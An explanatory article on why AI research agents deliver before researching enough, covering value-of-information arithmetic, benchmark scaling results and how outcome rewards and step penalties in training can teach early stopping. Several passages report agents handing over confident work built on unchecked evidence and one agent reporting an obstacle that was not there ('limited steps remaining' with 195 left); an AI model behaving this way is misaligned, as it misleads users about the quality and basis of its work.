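# Premature output in AI agents: why they deliver before researching enough, and what counters it

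## The decision to stop searching and deliver

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching the web or opening a page, receives the result, and chooses again until it delivers what the user asked for. Agents write reports, answer research questions, repair software and draft plans. At every step, they either look for more information or deliver. Premature output is the error of delivering when the agent still had the resources to do more research and that research would probably have improved the work.

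In a hypothetical example of the error, the manager of a forty-person office asks an agent for a plan to move the firm's files from one storage provider to another. The agent runs three searches, reads only the titles and excerpts in the results, and writes four fluent pages with a timetable, a budget and a list of risks. The timetable allots one weekend to the transfer, but the old provider caps daily exports, so the transfer will take five weeks. The cap is listed on the provider's help page, which was the second result of the first search. The manager cannot tell from the plan that the agent never opened that page.

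### The agent loop

Most research agents follow a pattern called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, in which the model repeatedly writes a brief thought, takes an action and receives an observation. *Argus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set of actions: SEARCH returns the top ten results from a search engine, VISIT returns a summary of one page, and ANSWER ends the run with a final answer and a short rationale. The deliverable is the answer, report, plan or code change that the agent hands over at the end. The trace is the full record of the run, including its reasoning, searches, results and output.

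The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It passes the model's queries to the search engine, returns the results, counts what the run has used and ends the run when the model chooses to deliver. A harness can also refuse a delivery, but the basic loop has no such check. The budget is the limit on the searches, money, time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that a run may use. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the budget from the cost, which is what the run consumed. When an agent stops early, the cost is lower than the budget.

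An agent can deliver at any step, including the first, because delivering only requires writing text. Delivering ends the task, whereas after a search the agent can still search again or deliver. A long task therefore gives an agent many chances to stop too soon. If an agent had a 5% chance of delivering prematurely at each step, independently of the other steps, it would complete twenty necessary steps in only 36% of runs.

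In most systems the model itself decides when to stop searching and deliver. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that sends out subagents to search, reads what they bring back and decides whether more searching is needed. The system leaves this loop "once sufficient information is gathered". For the deliverable, evidence is sufficient when what the agent gathered during the run is enough to support the main claims. The agent in the office example had gathered no evidence for its one-weekend timetable.

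### Two errors of one decision

Agents can also over-search, which means they keep gathering information that the deliverable does not need or that no longer helps. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Gungordu et al., 2026) treats premature stopping and excessive retrieval as failures of one control problem, for which a training signal that scores only the final answer gives little guidance. Anthropic's early research agents kept searching when they already had sufficient results, launched fifty subagents for simple queries and scoured the web for sources that did not exist.

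Searching too much wastes money and time, and it can also make the result worse. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on teaching models when to stop, points out that extra text in a model's input may lead it to rely on spurious information.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of over-search. The researchers gave seven agents questions that need two linked facts, a budget of eight actions, and a search tool that could be sabotaged to return paragraphs belonging to other questions. The models whose judgments the team recorded called these results useless 97–100% of the time, yet most of the agents kept searching. After five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, reached that point on 284 questions and answered one of them.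 When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right. The basic prompt mentioned neither the budget nor that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search was more reasonable than these figures suggest, though the agents had enough evidence to conclude that the tool was broken.

A poor deliverable after a short search does not prove premature output. The information may be missing from the open web or behind a paywall, or the agent may lack the skill to find it, and in those cases more searching by the same agent would not help. Stopping can also be sensible when the evidence is thin, if another search would take more resources than its results could justify. Distinguishing these cases from premature output requires knowing what the same agent would have delivered if it had kept searching.

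The number of searches an agent makes gives a rough hint of whether it stopped too early. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of browsing agents on Korean topics, compares runs that ended in right and wrong answers under a limit of ten search calls. Most models used more calls on the questions they got wrong, often coming close to the limit, which suggests inability or too low a limit. A.X-4.0 used fewer calls when it was wrong, as one would expect from premature stopping. Doubling the limit to twenty calls lowered one model's accuracy by 1% and raised another's by 4%. These averages cannot show whether a particular run stopped too early, because hard questions lead to both more searches and more errors.

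### Satisficing

No agent can research everything, so stopping before the research is perfect is not necessarily a mistake. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for one way people choose when they cannot compare every option. They set a standard, examine options one at a time, and accept the first that meets it.

Satisficing, or accepting the first option that is good enough, is rational when examining each option uses up something of value and the standard takes that into account. Suppose the options are worth anything from 0 to 100 points, all values equally likely, and finding each one deducts 2 points. The best policy is to accept the first option worth at least 80, because one more search would improve on an 80 by an average of exactly 2 points, which only offsets the deduction. If each search deducts 8 points, the best standard falls to 60. Holding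 out for 95 would give a worse result on average in both cases.

The calculation assumes that the searcher can see what an option is worth, but an agent has to estimate whether its draft is right. If its working standard amounts to "this looks like a complete plan", a fluent model can meet it after three searches, or after none. Satisficing is then no longer a sensible way to save effort, because the standard doesn't track anything the user cares about.

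### The value of another search

A better standard is for the agent to search again while the expected improvement in the deliverable outweighs the effort of searching. Decision theorists call this expected improvement the value of information. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same comparison to an agent that can ask its user questions. The agent weighs the expected benefit of an answer against the effort the question demands of the user.

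In a small example of the rule, an agent has two candidate answers, A with a 0.6 probability of being correct and B with a 0.4 probability. A correct answer earns 100 points and a wrong one earns none. One more search deducts 5 points and has a 0.9 probability of indicating the correct answer.

If the agent delivers now, it chooses A and is right 60% of the time. If it searches first, there are two possible results:

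- The search points to A, which happens with a probability of 0.58 (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). The probability of A rises to 0.93.
- The search points to B, which happens with a probability of 0.42. The probability of B rises to 0.86, and the agent switches.

The agent does best to follow the search result either way, which raises its probability of being correct from 0.60 to 0.90. That increase is worth 30 points, and subtracting 5 points for the search leaves a net gain of 25.

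If the starting probability of A is instead 0.95, a search that points to B would lower it to about 0.68. That is still above one half, so the agent would deliver A regardless. The search cannot change the choice, so its gain is 0 and the agent would lose the 5 points deducted for searching. In this example, a search can change the choice only if the starting probability is below 0.90, and its expected gain exceeds the 5-point deduction only below 0.85. Information has value here only if it could change a decision, so a tenth page that confirms what nine others established adds nothing to the answer, however relevant it is.

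The rule is fragile because it depends on the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. An agent that is right 60% of the time but puts its chance at 95% calculates that the search is worth nothing, so it stops and forgoes the 25 points it would have gained by searching. Overconfidence of this kind is common in language models, and it produces premature output even when the agent applies a sound rule correctly. An underconfident agent also loses points. If A has a probability of 0.95 but the agent believes it is 0.6, the agent searches, follows the result, and is right 90% of the time. It loses 5 points of correctness in addition to the 5 deducted for the search.

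Liu, Qu and colleagues state the problem more generally. At each step, the agent's policy (its rule for choosing) either continues or terminates. On termination, the reward is the answer's quality multiplied by γ^t, where t is the number of steps taken and γ is a number no greater than 1 that penalises delay. With γ at 0.95, an answer delivered at step ten keeps about 60% of its value. An agent with a 60% chance of being right should then take one more step only if doing so raises that chance above 63%. The size of the increase is hard to judge because the agent must forecast what its own future searches will find.

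### Why looking one search ahead can fail

Under the simple rule, the agent weighs only the next search, but some searches help only in combination. Suppose the agent must choose, for the office plan, between copying the files directly and converting them first. Direct copying works if the old provider exports the same format that the new provider accepts. Each provider uses one of two formats, which the agent considers equally likely. The right choice earns 100 points, and each search deducts 5.

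Looking up only the old provider's format, or only the new provider's, leaves the chance of a match at one half. Either search alone gains 0 points and deducts 5, so an agent that looks only one step ahead makes neither. Doing both would show whether the formats match and raise expected correctness from 0.5 to 1.0. That adds 50 points, or 40 after deducting 10 for the searches.

The same problem arises in the earlier example with A and B. After one search points to B, B has a probability of 0.86. A second search of the same kind would raise expected correctness to 0.90, a gain of about 4 points. This is less than the 5-point penalty for searching, so the one-step rule favours stopping. In 21% of cases, though, the second result contradicts the first and returns the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, where a third search would gain 25 points after the penalty. Once the agent counts that possibility,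 the second search is worth nearly 10 points, which exceeds its 5-point penalty.

Looking further ahead corrects the error but soon becomes unmanageable, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. In practice, an agent needs to estimate the value of a whole line of research, or plan before its first search by listing the facts the deliverable depends on.

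Repeated failure is an easier case, because each useless result is further evidence that the source is empty and makes the next search less likely to succeed. Suppose an agent has nothing worth delivering yet. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the information can be found, and if it can, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. A right answer earns 100 points and each search deducts 5. Before the deduction, the first search is worth 25 points on average. After one failure the next is worth about 17, and the values then fall to about 10, 6 and 3, so the agent should make up to four searches and then stop. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) derives a threshold of this type for an agent that can either search for a missing requirement or ask a person. The best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed and then ask. In the paper's example, an agent that has already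 asked keeps searching while it waits for a reply, but stops once five searches have failed.

### How performance rises with effort

The rule needs an estimate of how much another search would help, and test results give a rough idea. The most widely used test is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that three factors explained 95% of the variance in BrowseComp performance: the number of tokens used, which explained 80% by itself, the number of tool calls, and the choice of model. This correlation does not establish that more tokens would help on any given question. Anthropic also found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the newer Claude Sonnet 4 produced a larger gain than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

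A cleaner comparison keeps the same model and search engine and changes only how long the agent may search. *BrowseComp*, a set of results published in 2026 by OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, does this with limits of 1, 5 and 25 turns. The figures in brackets are the average cost per question.

| Model and search engine | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Perplexity | 35.8% ($0.14) | 66.5% ($0.51) | 89.0% ($0.99) |
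| GPT-5.6 Sol, Perplexity | 46.3% ($0.20) | 65.2% ($0.29) | 82.4% ($0.50) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Perplexity | 33.7% ($0.017) | 57.0% ($0.037) | 74.0% ($0.099) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Parallel | 20.0% ($0.005) | 35.2% ($0.007) | 69.1% ($0.060) |

For Claude Opus 5, going from one turn to five adds almost 8 percentage points of accuracy per extra turn, while going from five to twenty-five adds about 1 point per extra turn. Those last twenty turns together cost an extra $0.48 per question and yield 22.5 more right answers per hundred questions, or about $2.13 for each additional right answer. They are worth paying for if a right answer is worth more than that to the user.

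Two features of the test limit what we can learn from these curves about stopping. The models read only excerpts from search results, not full pages. The harness can also end a run on the smallest budget before the agent answers, as happened in one published example, so part of the steep early rise reflects these interruptions rather than the agent's decision to stop.

Accuracy keeps rising at much larger token budgets, but with diminishing returns. Zhang, Su and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating model tracks which pieces of evidence are missing and sends search agents to find them. Its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 55.0% at 0.4 million tokens per question to 86.2% at 25.6 million, and the team saw no flattening at the upper end. However, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount, about 5 points, while the extra tokens required grew from 0.4 million for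 the first doubling to 12.8 million for the last.

The gain also depends on how the extra effort is used. When the same team ran eight search agents independently and took a majority vote, accuracy rose only from 55.0% to 56.2%, because the agents largely found the same evidence. A system that began with eight agents and had the coordinator directing the work reached 74.5%. With a stronger underlying model, the majority vote scored 67.0%, below the 70.2% of a single run. *W&D* (2026), a study of agents that make several tool calls at once, found that more calls per turn always helped when a run was limited to 10 turns, but that a moderate number worked best when the limit was 100.

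Where a curve flattens also depends on the scoring. *DeepStress* (2026) tests search agents on collections that include unreliable documents, with budgets of up to 100 tool calls. Correct answers increased with budget at rates that varied by system, and models set to reason at length kept improving with larger budgets. On a second score, which gives partial credit for declining to answer when the documents are unreliable, several systems levelled off after only a few calls. A benchmark that counts only correct answers overstates the value of long searches to users who also value an honest "I could not establish this".

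The evidence is thinner for reports and other professional work than for short factual answers. In the document it published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic gives results from GDPval-AA, in which judges compare pairs of documents, slides and spreadsheets without knowing which model made them. The model's highest effort setting scored 1861, while the next one down scored 1827 and used 25% fewer output tokens. On the usual formula for such ratings, the highest setting would win about 55% of direct comparisons, a small gain for a third more tokens. However, the effort setting affects all of the model's work, not just its searching. For open-ended research reports, the evidence instead suggests that more searching would help. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model of that name, attributes a shortfall on such tasks to shallow searching and reliance on what the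 model remembered from training. This is the developers' explanation, and they provide no curve to support it.

Accuracy can also stay flat as an agent's tool-call limit rises because the agent stops before reaching the limit. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model from Google, limits of 10, 30 and 100 calls for each of its tools. Its accuracy on BrowseComp barely changed, from 10.3% to 10.5% to 12.6%. But the agent left most of the larger limits unused, so these scores don't show how much a hundred searches would help. It made about 8 searches per question with 10 allowed and about 14 with either 30 or 100 allowed, and even at the highest limit it opened only 1.4 pages per question. The researchers report that it stopped because it judged its answer sufficient or considered itself stuck. The same model with the same limits reached 24.6% in a different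 harness that added planning and checking and kept starting new attempts until the budget ran out.

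## How rewarding the finished product can teach early stopping

An agent that delivers with most of its budget unused may have learned to do so in training. Developers often train search agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An outcome reward scores only the final deliverable, while a process reward scores steps along the way, for example by checking whether a search found the needed evidence. Wang, Wei and colleagues point out in *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) that most recent work on training search agents relies almost entirely on outcome rewards. These rewards are easy to apply because the grader needs only a reference answer, but they don't measure how the agent reached its own answer.

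A widely used training procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It works in four steps:

1. The model attempts the same task several times. Its choice of words is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. The grader scores the final product of each attempt.
3. The procedure subtracts the group's average score from each score. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The procedure raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage, and lowers it for attempts with a negative one.

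Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a search query, a line of reasoning or the final answer.

### Eight attempts at one question

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a question. Two give the right answer from memory, three give it after research, and three are wrong. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.625. Subtracting the average gives each right attempt an advantage of 0.375 and each wrong one −0.625. GRPO then divides these by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives about 0.77 and −1.29. Training therefore reinforces the right answers from memory as strongly as the researched ones.

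The same problem arises within a single attempt. If an agent made four searches and only one of them found the answer, training reinforces all four equally. If the agent found the right page but misread it, training discourages the good search along with the misreading.

Whether training moves the agent towards guessing depends on how the three wrong attempts came about:

- If all three were guesses, guessing was right in two attempts out of five and research in three out of three. The advantages of the guesses add up to −1.125, so guessing becomes less likely.
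- If all three followed research, guessing was right in two attempts out of two and research in only three out of six. The advantages of the guesses add up to +0.75, so guessing becomes more likely.

The sum for any strategy is the number of attempts that used it, multiplied by the difference between its success rate and the group's average. An outcome reward therefore favours whichever strategy succeeds more often on the training tasks, whether or not it stops early. When guessing and research succeed equally often, the reward does not favour research over guessing.

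If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. So when a question is too hard for any attempt to get right, training on it doesn't teach the model to search longer.

### Penalties on steps and length

Some developers subtract points for each search or step to make agents cheaper to run. Suppose each of the three researched answers took four searches, and the grader deducts 0.05 per search from a right answer. The researched answers then score 0.8 each, and the average falls to 0.55. A right guess has an advantage of 0.45, compared with 0.25 for a right answer after research.

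GRPO's division by the standard deviation can give a tiny penalty a large effect on training. Suppose all eight attempts at an easy question are right, four from memory and four after one search, and a search deducts only 0.01. The scores are 1 and 0.99, and the standard deviation is 0.005. After the division, the answers from memory have an advantage of +1 and the researched answers −1, both larger in size than the 0.77 for being right in the earlier example. Discouraging search is sound on this question, because the search was unnecessary, but the model may also become less likely to search on questions where it needs to.

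Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of damage in *SAAS* when they trained a search agent with a fixed penalty on search calls. The agent's searches fell sharply, its accuracy stayed below that of an agent trained on answers alone, and its training collapsed at around step 250. They attribute the damage mainly to the agent skipping searches it needed.

The discount γ from the previous section, which multiplies the reward at each extra step, has a similar effect. In the example with answers A and B, searching first is then worth 0.90γ and delivering at once is worth 0.60, so searching is better only when γ is above two thirds. Below that, delivering at once is optimal even if the agent could research for longer, because a certain answer after two steps would be worth less than 0.45.

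A discount that harsh would be unusual, but a mild one has the same effect when research takes many steps. At 0.95 per step, if the agent needs eight steps to get from 0.60 to 0.90, the researched answer is worth slightly less than 0.60, so stopping at once is again optimal. At 0.99 per step, this happens when the research takes 41 steps. Stopping is the right choice if the discount matches how much delay reduces the answer's value to the user, but if the discount is harsher than that, the agent learns premature output by correctly maximising its reward.

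### Averaging over tokens

Training code can also favour short answers without anyone intending it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that GRPO averages the push over the tokens in a response. If a right answer of 100 tokens and another of 1,000 both have an advantage of 0.375, each token in the short one gets ten times the push, so training favours brevity among right answers. Among wrong answers it favours length, because a longer answer spreads the penalty over more tokens. The team found the same averaging in five open implementations of PPO, an older training method whose formula does not call for it.

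Whether responses get longer or shorter overall depends on how often the model is right. According to *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), training only on right answers favours shorter responses, while training only on wrong ones favours longer ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports a matching result for a related method: a model trained on both kinds of answer wrote more than one trained only on right answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that responses shorten when accuracy is high and lengthen when it is low. It describes the effect as minor in GRPO, where the two pushes roughly balance, and larger in a variant called GSPO.

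Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the averaging made responses longer. They trained a small model on maths problems, and its responses kept growing even after its scores had nearly stopped improving. When they removed both the averaging and the division by the standard deviation, the growth stopped and wrong answers became much shorter. The model had no search tool, so the result covers only the length of its reasoning, not the number of searches. Averaging might still encourage early stopping in an agent that is already right most of the time, because short right answers would then dominate its training, but an explicit penalty is a more likely cause.

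### Tasks and graders that do not require research

The choice of training tasks matters because a model can answer many common test questions from memory. In the results Wang and colleagues list, a 7-billion-parameter model that didn't search was right on 18% of questions on average across seven sets, and on 41% in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The share can also grow during training. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the agent could answer 12.7% of questions without searching at training step 100 and 24.3% at step 300.

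When a model reliably remembers the answer to a question, research cannot raise its score, so even a small penalty on research makes answering without it the better strategy. GRPO's scaling adds to this effect. Liu, Chen and colleagues show that it gives extra weight to questions that nearly every attempt gets right or nearly every attempt gets wrong, and the easiest questions are the most likely to be answerable from memory.

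Most graders see the deliverable but not the research behind it. If a grader scored the office plan from the previous section on clarity and completeness, without already knowing about the export cap, the one-weekend timetable would score as well as a correct five-week timetable, and the agent would lose no points for skipping the help page.

A reference answer solves much of this problem for short questions, but reports are harder to grade. *KARL* (2026), in which the software company Databricks explains how it trained a search agent, describes a grader that compares each report with a list of facts the report should contain. This comparison can reveal a missing fact, but not whether the agent found a fact in a document or remembered it. Wang and colleagues compared a reward for the final answer with a reward for the retrieved passages, as described below, but only on short questions, so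 their results don't show how much grading only the finished report contributes to early stopping.

### Flawed searching after outcome-only training

Wang and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on an outcome reward alone and examined how the resulting agents searched. The training questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages. Each search returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and an agent had at most four turns. An answer scored 1 if it matched a reference answer exactly, apart from details such as capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. The prompt let the agent answer directly if it needed no further knowledge.

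The team then tested the agents on seven question sets and looked for three flaws:

- **No search:** the agent answers from memory, even when the question requires outside information.
- **Duplicate queries:** the agent sends the same query more than once.
- **Invalid searches:** the agent writes a broken search command or a meaningless query.

The 3B agent showed at least one flaw in 23.4% of its runs. It retrieved text containing the right answer, a measure the team calls recall, in 43.2% of those runs and 64.5% of the others. The 7B agent's recall was 37.4% in flawed runs and 67.9% in the others. The gap in accuracy was wider. The 3B agent was right in 19.8% of its flawed runs and 52.0% of the others, and the 7B agent in 17.4% and 56.9%.

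The size of the accuracy gap is uncertain because the 3B agent's two accuracy figures imply an overall accuracy of about 44%, but the paper reports 36%. The recall figures do fit the overall recall of 59.5%.

These comparisons also do not establish that the flaws caused the errors. Hard questions can lead to both repeated queries and wrong answers, and a run without a search has zero recall by definition. Of the three flaws, only skipping the search is a form of early stopping, while duplicate queries are over-search. The behavioural analysis also did not measure the same models before training, so it shows that an outcome reward failed to remove the flaws, not that it created them. Two thirds of the 3B agent's failures to retrieve the answer, and four fifths of the 7B agent's, came in runs with none of the three flaws.

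### Training search before answers

The team's remedy, DeSA, separates learning to search from learning to answer. In the first stage, the agent receives a process reward of 1 if any retrieved passage contains a reference answer and 0 otherwise, whatever its final answer. In the second stage, it receives the usual outcome reward. The table shows the results for the 3B agent.

| Training of the 3B agent | Runs with a search flaw | Recall | Exact-match accuracy |
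|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 23.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
| DeSA after the search stage | 14.6% | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| DeSA after both stages | 7.0% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

Average accuracy across the seven question sets, weighted equally, rose from 33.6% to 36.3% for the 3B agent and from 39.6% to 41.8% for the 7B agent. The 3B agent's accuracy rose from 23.2% to 34.7% on Bamboogle, a set of handwritten questions that combine several facts, but fell from 39.7% to 37.5% on Natural Questions.

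Variations on the method suggest that separating the two rewards into stages helps. When the team gave the 3B agent an equal mix of both rewards in a single stage, its average accuracy was 35.0%, about halfway between outcome-only training and DeSA. Adding a penalty for flawed searches to the first stage reduced the share of runs with flaws to 5.1% by the end of that stage, but recall fell behind during training, and final accuracy was 34.7%.

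Rewarding the search instead of the finished product also gives the agent an incomplete target. With the process reward, the agent's accuracy peaked about 50 steps into the first stage and then dropped abruptly, while recall kept rising. The agent was learning to retrieve the answer but not to give it. The researchers had to end the stage just before this drop. When they switched to the second stage later, the agent needed much more training to recover.

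### Over-search after similar training

Tang and colleagues used an outcome reward and found almost the opposite behaviour. At the start of training, their agent skipped searching in some runs, but by step 50 it almost always searched. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence kept rising and approached 50%. The trained 7B agent searched on every test question that it could have answered from memory.

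This result is expected from the eight-attempt arithmetic when searching improves accuracy and carries no penalty. The untrained 7B model answered 29.1% of the test questions correctly from memory, while the trained agent reached 50.2% with searches. Within most groups, searching earns a higher score, so training reinforces it. A fifth search deducts no points, so the agent has no incentive to stop after the second.

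The two teams' set-ups were very similar. Both used the same two Qwen models, almost the same prompt, the same training sets, the 2018 copy of Wikipedia and GRPO. The main known differences are these:

| | Wang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score for an answer | 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0 | F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words |
| Attempts per question | 5 | 8 |
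| Limit on an attempt | 4 turns | 5 searches |
| Behaviour after outcome-only training | Some runs skip, repeat or garble searches | Almost every run searches, often too much |

The scoring rule could explain part of the contrast. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the agent writes "Paris, France", an exact-match grader gives 0, while F1 gives 0.67. Exact matching can therefore give good research a score of 0 because of how the answer is worded, which weakens the signal in favour of searching. Larger groups also help. If each attempt at research has a one-in-five chance of success, a group of five attempts contains at least one success 67% of the time, and a group of eight 83% of the time. Neither team tested these explanations by changing one setting at a time.

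The teams' choice of measures explains only part of the difference, because agents trained on outcome rewards can acquire very different search habits. Tang and colleagues also tested Search-R1, an earlier agent trained with outcome rewards for exact-match answers, whose method Wang and colleagues used as their main baseline. The 7B version of Search-R1 searched on 83% of the questions it could have answered from memory, made 1.25 searches per question and was right 42.9% of the time. Tang and colleagues' own outcome-trained agent searched on 100% of such questions, made 2.94 searches per question and was right 50.2% of the time.

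The SAAS method tries to remove excess searches without causing early stopping. For each training question, the agent makes four attempts with search disabled and four with search available. If at least two of the attempts without search are right, a right answer loses 0.05 points for every search. If none of them is right but at least one attempt with search is, a right answer loses points only for searches beyond the smallest number that any successful attempt used. In all other cases there is no penalty. The penalties begin only after the agent has stopped improving on the plain outcome reward.

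SAAS cut the 7B agent's searches from 2.94 to 0.97 per question, while accuracy fell from 50.2% to 48.7%. Accuracy did not fall on TriviaQA, but it dropped from 57.6% to 53.6% on HotpotQA, so some of the removed searches had been useful. One likely reason is that a lucky attempt can succeed with very few searches, and its search count then becomes the standard for the other attempts. The 3B agent's accuracy was 40.9% when the team applied the penalties from the start of training, compared with 45.8% when they applied them later.

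### Answering on partial evidence

*KARL* extends the evidence to a larger open model, GLM 4.5 Air, and to much longer searches. The company trained the model on two kinds of task: hard questions with a single answer, which allowed up to 200 steps, and biomedical reports, which allowed up to 50. The training procedure differs from GRPO, but it also compares eight attempts at the same question and gives every part of a run the run's final score. *KARL* reports no penalty for length.

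On questions that the original model had already answered correctly in all sixteen attempts, training only on the single-answer questions cut the average search from 51 steps to 36. For biomedical reports, the median rose from four steps to six, although the later figure comes from a new set of questions. The agent trained on both tasks also became more accurate, with its score rising from 44.7 to 58.5 on the hard questions and from 66.0 to 80.2 on the reports.

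The authors present one case of stopping on partial evidence as efficient. The task was to name the publisher of a graphic novel from five clues. The original model found the right publisher by its fourth query, but it could not confirm that the author had another name matching a Star Wars character. It kept searching until it reached the 200-step limit and never answered. The trained agent could not confirm that clue either, but it answered correctly after 57 steps in one attempt and 7 in another. The authors describe this as stopping when further searches add little evidence, which is a good reason to stop under the value-of-information rule.

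They count another early stop as a failure. The agent had to identify a cricket match from nine statistical clues. It retrieved the right scorecard, but instead of adding up the figures to check the clues, it kept searching for a page that already gave the totals. After 13 searches it gave up and suggested that the match might be hypothetical. It wrote "limited steps remaining" in its trace when it still had 195. More searching would not have helped much, because the agent already had the evidence and needed to do more work on it.

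The paper's distinction thus depends on whether the agent stopped because new searches had become unproductive or because the remaining reasoning was difficult. An outcome reward cannot directly separate these two cases. If the publisher had been wrong, the same decision to skip the fifth clue would have looked like premature output. Judging such decisions reliably would require collecting many of them and counting how often they ended in a right answer.

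The trained agent also gave up early more often than the original model. The authors suggest that it may have learned a false association between short runs and right answers. This could happen without any length penalty, because attempts that happen to find the answer quickly are short and score well, while attempts that never find it are long and score nothing. Training reinforces everything the successful attempts have in common, including their brevity. The agent could still be persistent. On a football question, it searched for 155 steps and found the answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, stopped after 25 steps and said that it could not determine the answer.

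People sometimes say that an agent that stops early "wants to finish". This is shorthand for saying that training has made the agent more likely to deliver its output in certain situations. Neither the phrase nor a remark in a trace about running out of steps is evidence that the model feels a drive to be done.

### Commercial models

The experiments on search training used open models, most with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and mostly short factual questions. Developers of commercial agents rarely publish the rewards they use, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given model learned from final answers alone, scored steps, penalties on length, or some mixture.

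Advantages are calculated the same way for a model of any size if its developer trains it by comparing the scores of finished products. The resulting behaviour is much harder to predict. Two teams trained the same small models in nearly the same way and got agents with different search habits, so their results are a poor basis for estimating how a commercial model will behave.

The behaviour of commercial agents does not show whether outcome rewards cause early stopping either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped early on the football question, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent in the previous section left most of its budget unused. An outcome reward could have caused both, but so could a length penalty, the instructions in the prompt or a mistaken judgment that the evidence was sufficient. To isolate the reward's effect, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model with different rewards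 and compare where they stop on the same tasks.

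## How agents misjudge whether they know enough

Whatever an agent has learned in training, its decision to stop in a given run depends on the text it has in view, which contains the task, its earlier reasoning and its search results. This text does not include pages the agent never opened, such as the help page with the export cap in the office example.

An agent therefore cannot compare its evidence with the evidence it is missing. It has to rely on indirect cues, such as whether its draft looks complete, whether it has found an acceptable option, or how long it has been running. Several of these cues can change while the evidence stays the same.

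### Scoring the evidence at each turn

In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how closely agents tie their answers to their evidence. For their benchmark, SeekBench, three experts labelled 190 traces of question-answering agents, containing more than 1,800 steps. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then labelled 28,493 traces from seven question sets. Agreement between the model and the experts was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among the experts was 0.81.

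At each turn, the evidence earns one point if it is clear and one point if it is sufficient. A total of 0 is poor, 1 is partial and 2 is good. The ideal agent answers when it has good evidence and at no other time. The calibration error measures how far an agent departs from this ideal in a run:

CE = P(0) × |A(0) − 0| + P(1) × |A(1) − 0| + P(2) × |A(2) − 1|

P(k) is the share of turns when the evidence scored k, and A(k) is the share of those turns when the agent answered. The team averages the result over all runs.

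Suppose the evidence scores 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2 over five turns. An agent that answers at the fourth turn has an error of 0. Answering one turn earlier, on partial evidence, gives an error of 0.33, and answering one turn later gives 0.2.

The team tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without a few worked examples in its prompt, as well as four search agents trained with reinforcement learning. The last column shows F1, the accuracy score that gives partial credit.

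| Agent | Answered without ever having good evidence | Had good evidence but never answered | Calibration error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 | 33.5 |
| Same model with worked examples | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 | 36.0 |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 | 36.0 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 | 38.3 |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 | 39.8 |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 | 39.3 |

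All four trained agents answered prematurely less often than the untrained model, which counts against the idea that reinforcement learning generally makes search agents stop too soon. Search-R1 reduced premature answers the most, but it also failed to answer in almost a fifth of runs despite having good evidence.

The calibration error hardly varies between agents, partly because the same mistake produces a smaller error in a longer run. An agent that answers on poor evidence at its first turn has an error of 1. If it answers on equally poor evidence at its tenth turn, its error is 0.1, because the nine turns without an answer count as correct. The shares of runs in the second and third columns are therefore more informative about stopping.

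*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites SeekBench for the claim that trained search agents answered before gathering sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. That figure appears in a SeekBench appendix on the timing of answers, but SeekBench's main results show that trained agents answered without ever reaching good evidence in 35.3% of runs. Both figures describe the same event, because a run ends with its answer, so they cannot both be shares of all runs. The lower figure is safer to use because it has an explicit definition and fits the results for the individual agents, none of which exceeds 46.1%.

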